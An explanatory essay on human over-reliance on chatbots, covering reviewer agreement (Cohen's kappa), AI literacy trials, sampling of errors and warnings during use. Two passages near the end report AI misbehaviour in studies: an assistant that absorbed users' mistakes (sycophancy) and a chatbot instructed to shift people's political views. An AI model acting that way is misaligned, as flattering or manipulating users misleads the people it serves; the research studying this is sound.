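Colleagues who handle the same outputs need to read them the same way, or a client's treatment will depend on who is working that day. Suppose two reviewers at an advice service, Ana and Ben, decide whether a chatbot's answer can go straight to a client or needs a specialist's check. They begin by judging 50 answers separately, so that neither influences the other.

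Ana and Ben disagree about 18 answers. When they compare notes, they find that Ana passes answers that contain the word "likely" and Ben sends them for a check. They agree to pass such an answer if it links to an official source, write down this rule, and separately judge 50 new answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 20 | 28 |
| Only Ana passes it | 12 | 3 |
| Only Ben passes it | 6 | 2 |
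| Both send it for a check | 12 | 17 |
| Raw agreement | 64% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which they made the same decision. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Before the session, Ana passed 64% of answers and Ben 52%. If their decisions had been unrelated, they would both have passed 0.64 × 0.52 = 33.3% of answers and both have checked 0.36 × 0.48 = 17.3%, so chance agreement was 50.6%. Their raw agreement was 64%, which gives a kappa of (0.64 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.27. After the session, chance agreement was 52% and kappa was 0.79.

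Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when problems are rare. If Ana and Ben passed the same 46 of 50 answers and each flagged two that the other had passed, they would agree 92% of the time without agreeing on a single problem, and kappa would be slightly below zero.

For ratings on a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. Stringham and colleagues used it to compare a language model's ratings from 1 to 5 with a person's, and got 0.74 or 0.84 depending on how heavily they penalised large disagreements.

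Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Suppose a specialist later finds that three of the 20 answers both reviewers passed before the session were wrong, and 11 of the 28 they both passed afterwards. The new rule made them pass answers with official links, but some of the linked pages didn't support the answers. Kappa would still have risen from 0.27 to 0.79. A session should therefore include some outputs whose correct reading is known, and measure accuracy as well as agreement. Agreement is enough only for pure conventions, such as which range of probabilities an office will call "likely".

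People may also trust a machine because it agrees with them. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three experiments in which people had little information about how well a model performed. Their reliance on the model depended partly on how much it agreed with them when they felt confident. A reviewer who is confidently wrong could therefore trust a chatbot that makes the same mistake.

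### Lessons about chatbots

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied how lessons in machine learning affect laypeople's reliance on predictive models. Since 2025, researchers have tested similar lessons with language models, and the results have been mixed.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text made no significant difference to that rate. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read the text rejected more of the correct advice. But the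 experiment had 36 participants, according to the thesis version, *High school students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, so it could have missed any benefit that was not very large.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop. They learned why chatbots make mistakes, discussed common problems in chatbot answers as a class, and then worked in small groups. Each group predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

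Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot for six science problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

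Pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher final scores. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The study also can't separate the effect of the class discussion from that of the rest of the workshop.

The pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training and then rated their AI literacy higher than a comparison group rated theirs. Because these are also self-ratings, it is hard to know how much people gained from the lesson.

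In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training. The training had covered critical evaluation of AI output. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which for half of the doctors contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If all of that loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

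Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so it does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The same problem affects a result more favorable to training. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, the speaker credits an AI literacy course with a 27.5-point improvement in diagnosis. But all 60 doctors in an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had received AI training. That trial tested the effect of access to a language model, so it does not show how much the training helped.

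### Failures that the sample misses

People can learn only from failures that appear in the sample. If a chatbot makes a certain serious mistake in one answer out of 100, a random sample of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of missing it. Organisers can add examples deliberately, but people who see errors in half of the sample may expect them in half of all answers, so they also need to know the real error rate.

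A sample in which the AI does too well carries the opposite risk. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The study does not show how much the flawless start contributed, but staff trained only on a supplier's best examples would get much the same introduction.

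A system may also perform differently on new kinds of cases. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, warn that this makes feedback based on one set of data unreliable.

General-purpose chatbots are especially difficult to teach about because many of their errors do not follow simple boundaries. Stringham and colleagues judge whether a group of questions is worth teaching about with two measures:

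coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A rule such as "be careful with hard questions" has high coverage but a low error ratio, so people who follow it will doubt many correct answers, while a rule about one kind of equation may have a high error ratio but cover few of the errors. The researchers sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill required and looked for skills where a model got at least one answer in three wrong. They found one such skill for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors, so a user who learned to distrust the model on that skill would have no warning of the other 88.8%.

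Some errors have little to do with the topic. Gemma misread a small program because its input names were misleading, so a rule about programming questions would have been much too broad. Users can also contribute to errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to incorporate their mistakes. Training in how to write prompts reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. The same chatbot's reliability can therefore differ between people who ask about the same thing.

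### Lessons that fade or go out of date

Most of these experiments tested people within an hour or two of training, though Clerc and colleagues waited two days. People may forget a lesson in the following weeks, or may never have learned anything that applies to new cases.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a study of 67 people with sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not build lasting skill at recognising it. Participants were learning to judge news rather than AI outputs, but a calibration session could fail in the same way if people remember only the sample answers.

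*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) sets out a stricter test, in which people check new claims without AI help 7 to 14 days after training. A test after one week cannot show that an effect lasts for months. If the same people are tested again later, the first test will have given them extra practice. Researchers can deal with this by testing some people only at the later date.

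A lesson can also go out of date while people still remember it. In the 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues noted that people's understanding of an AI has to change whenever the AI does. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills with high error rates, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one such skill. Someone who still followed the five rules for GPT-3.5 would have avoided the newer model on problems it could mostly solve.

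*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists version drift and faults caused by updates among the problems of systems built on language models. After an update, an organisation could run the old sample cases through the new model and retrain users only where the results differ. This would show which lessons were out of date, but it might miss new failures outside the sample.

### Brief help during use

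The courses and workshops took between 20 minutes and 20 hours. That can be worthwhile for a radiologist who will use the same system every day, but someone with a single question about a broken refrigerator will not do 20 practice cases first. Feedback during use takes much less time and does not require users to remember earlier training. For example, the Explanation Navigator corrected people's misreadings of charts as they asked questions.

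Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested two cues with 72 doctors who had already had AI training. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

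This result is encouraging because the cues helped people whose training had not been enough. But the trial does not show which of the two cues was responsible, and three language models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all make. Users would also have to learn how far to trust the light.

Warnings take even less effort to provide, but their effect depends on whether people know enough to act on them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of using language models for health information reduced trust but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on them. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident about this, while those who knew less mainly lost trust.

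More specific warnings can work well for a narrower purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. A short warning that chatbots can have such instructions, and may present information selectively, cut the change in people's beliefs by 48% without significantly reducing their general trust in AI.

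However, resisting persuasion is easier than catching errors. A person can resist persuasion by giving less weight to everything the chatbot writes, including sound arguments. To catch an error, they have to identify which answer is wrong, and a general warning doesn't help them do that.
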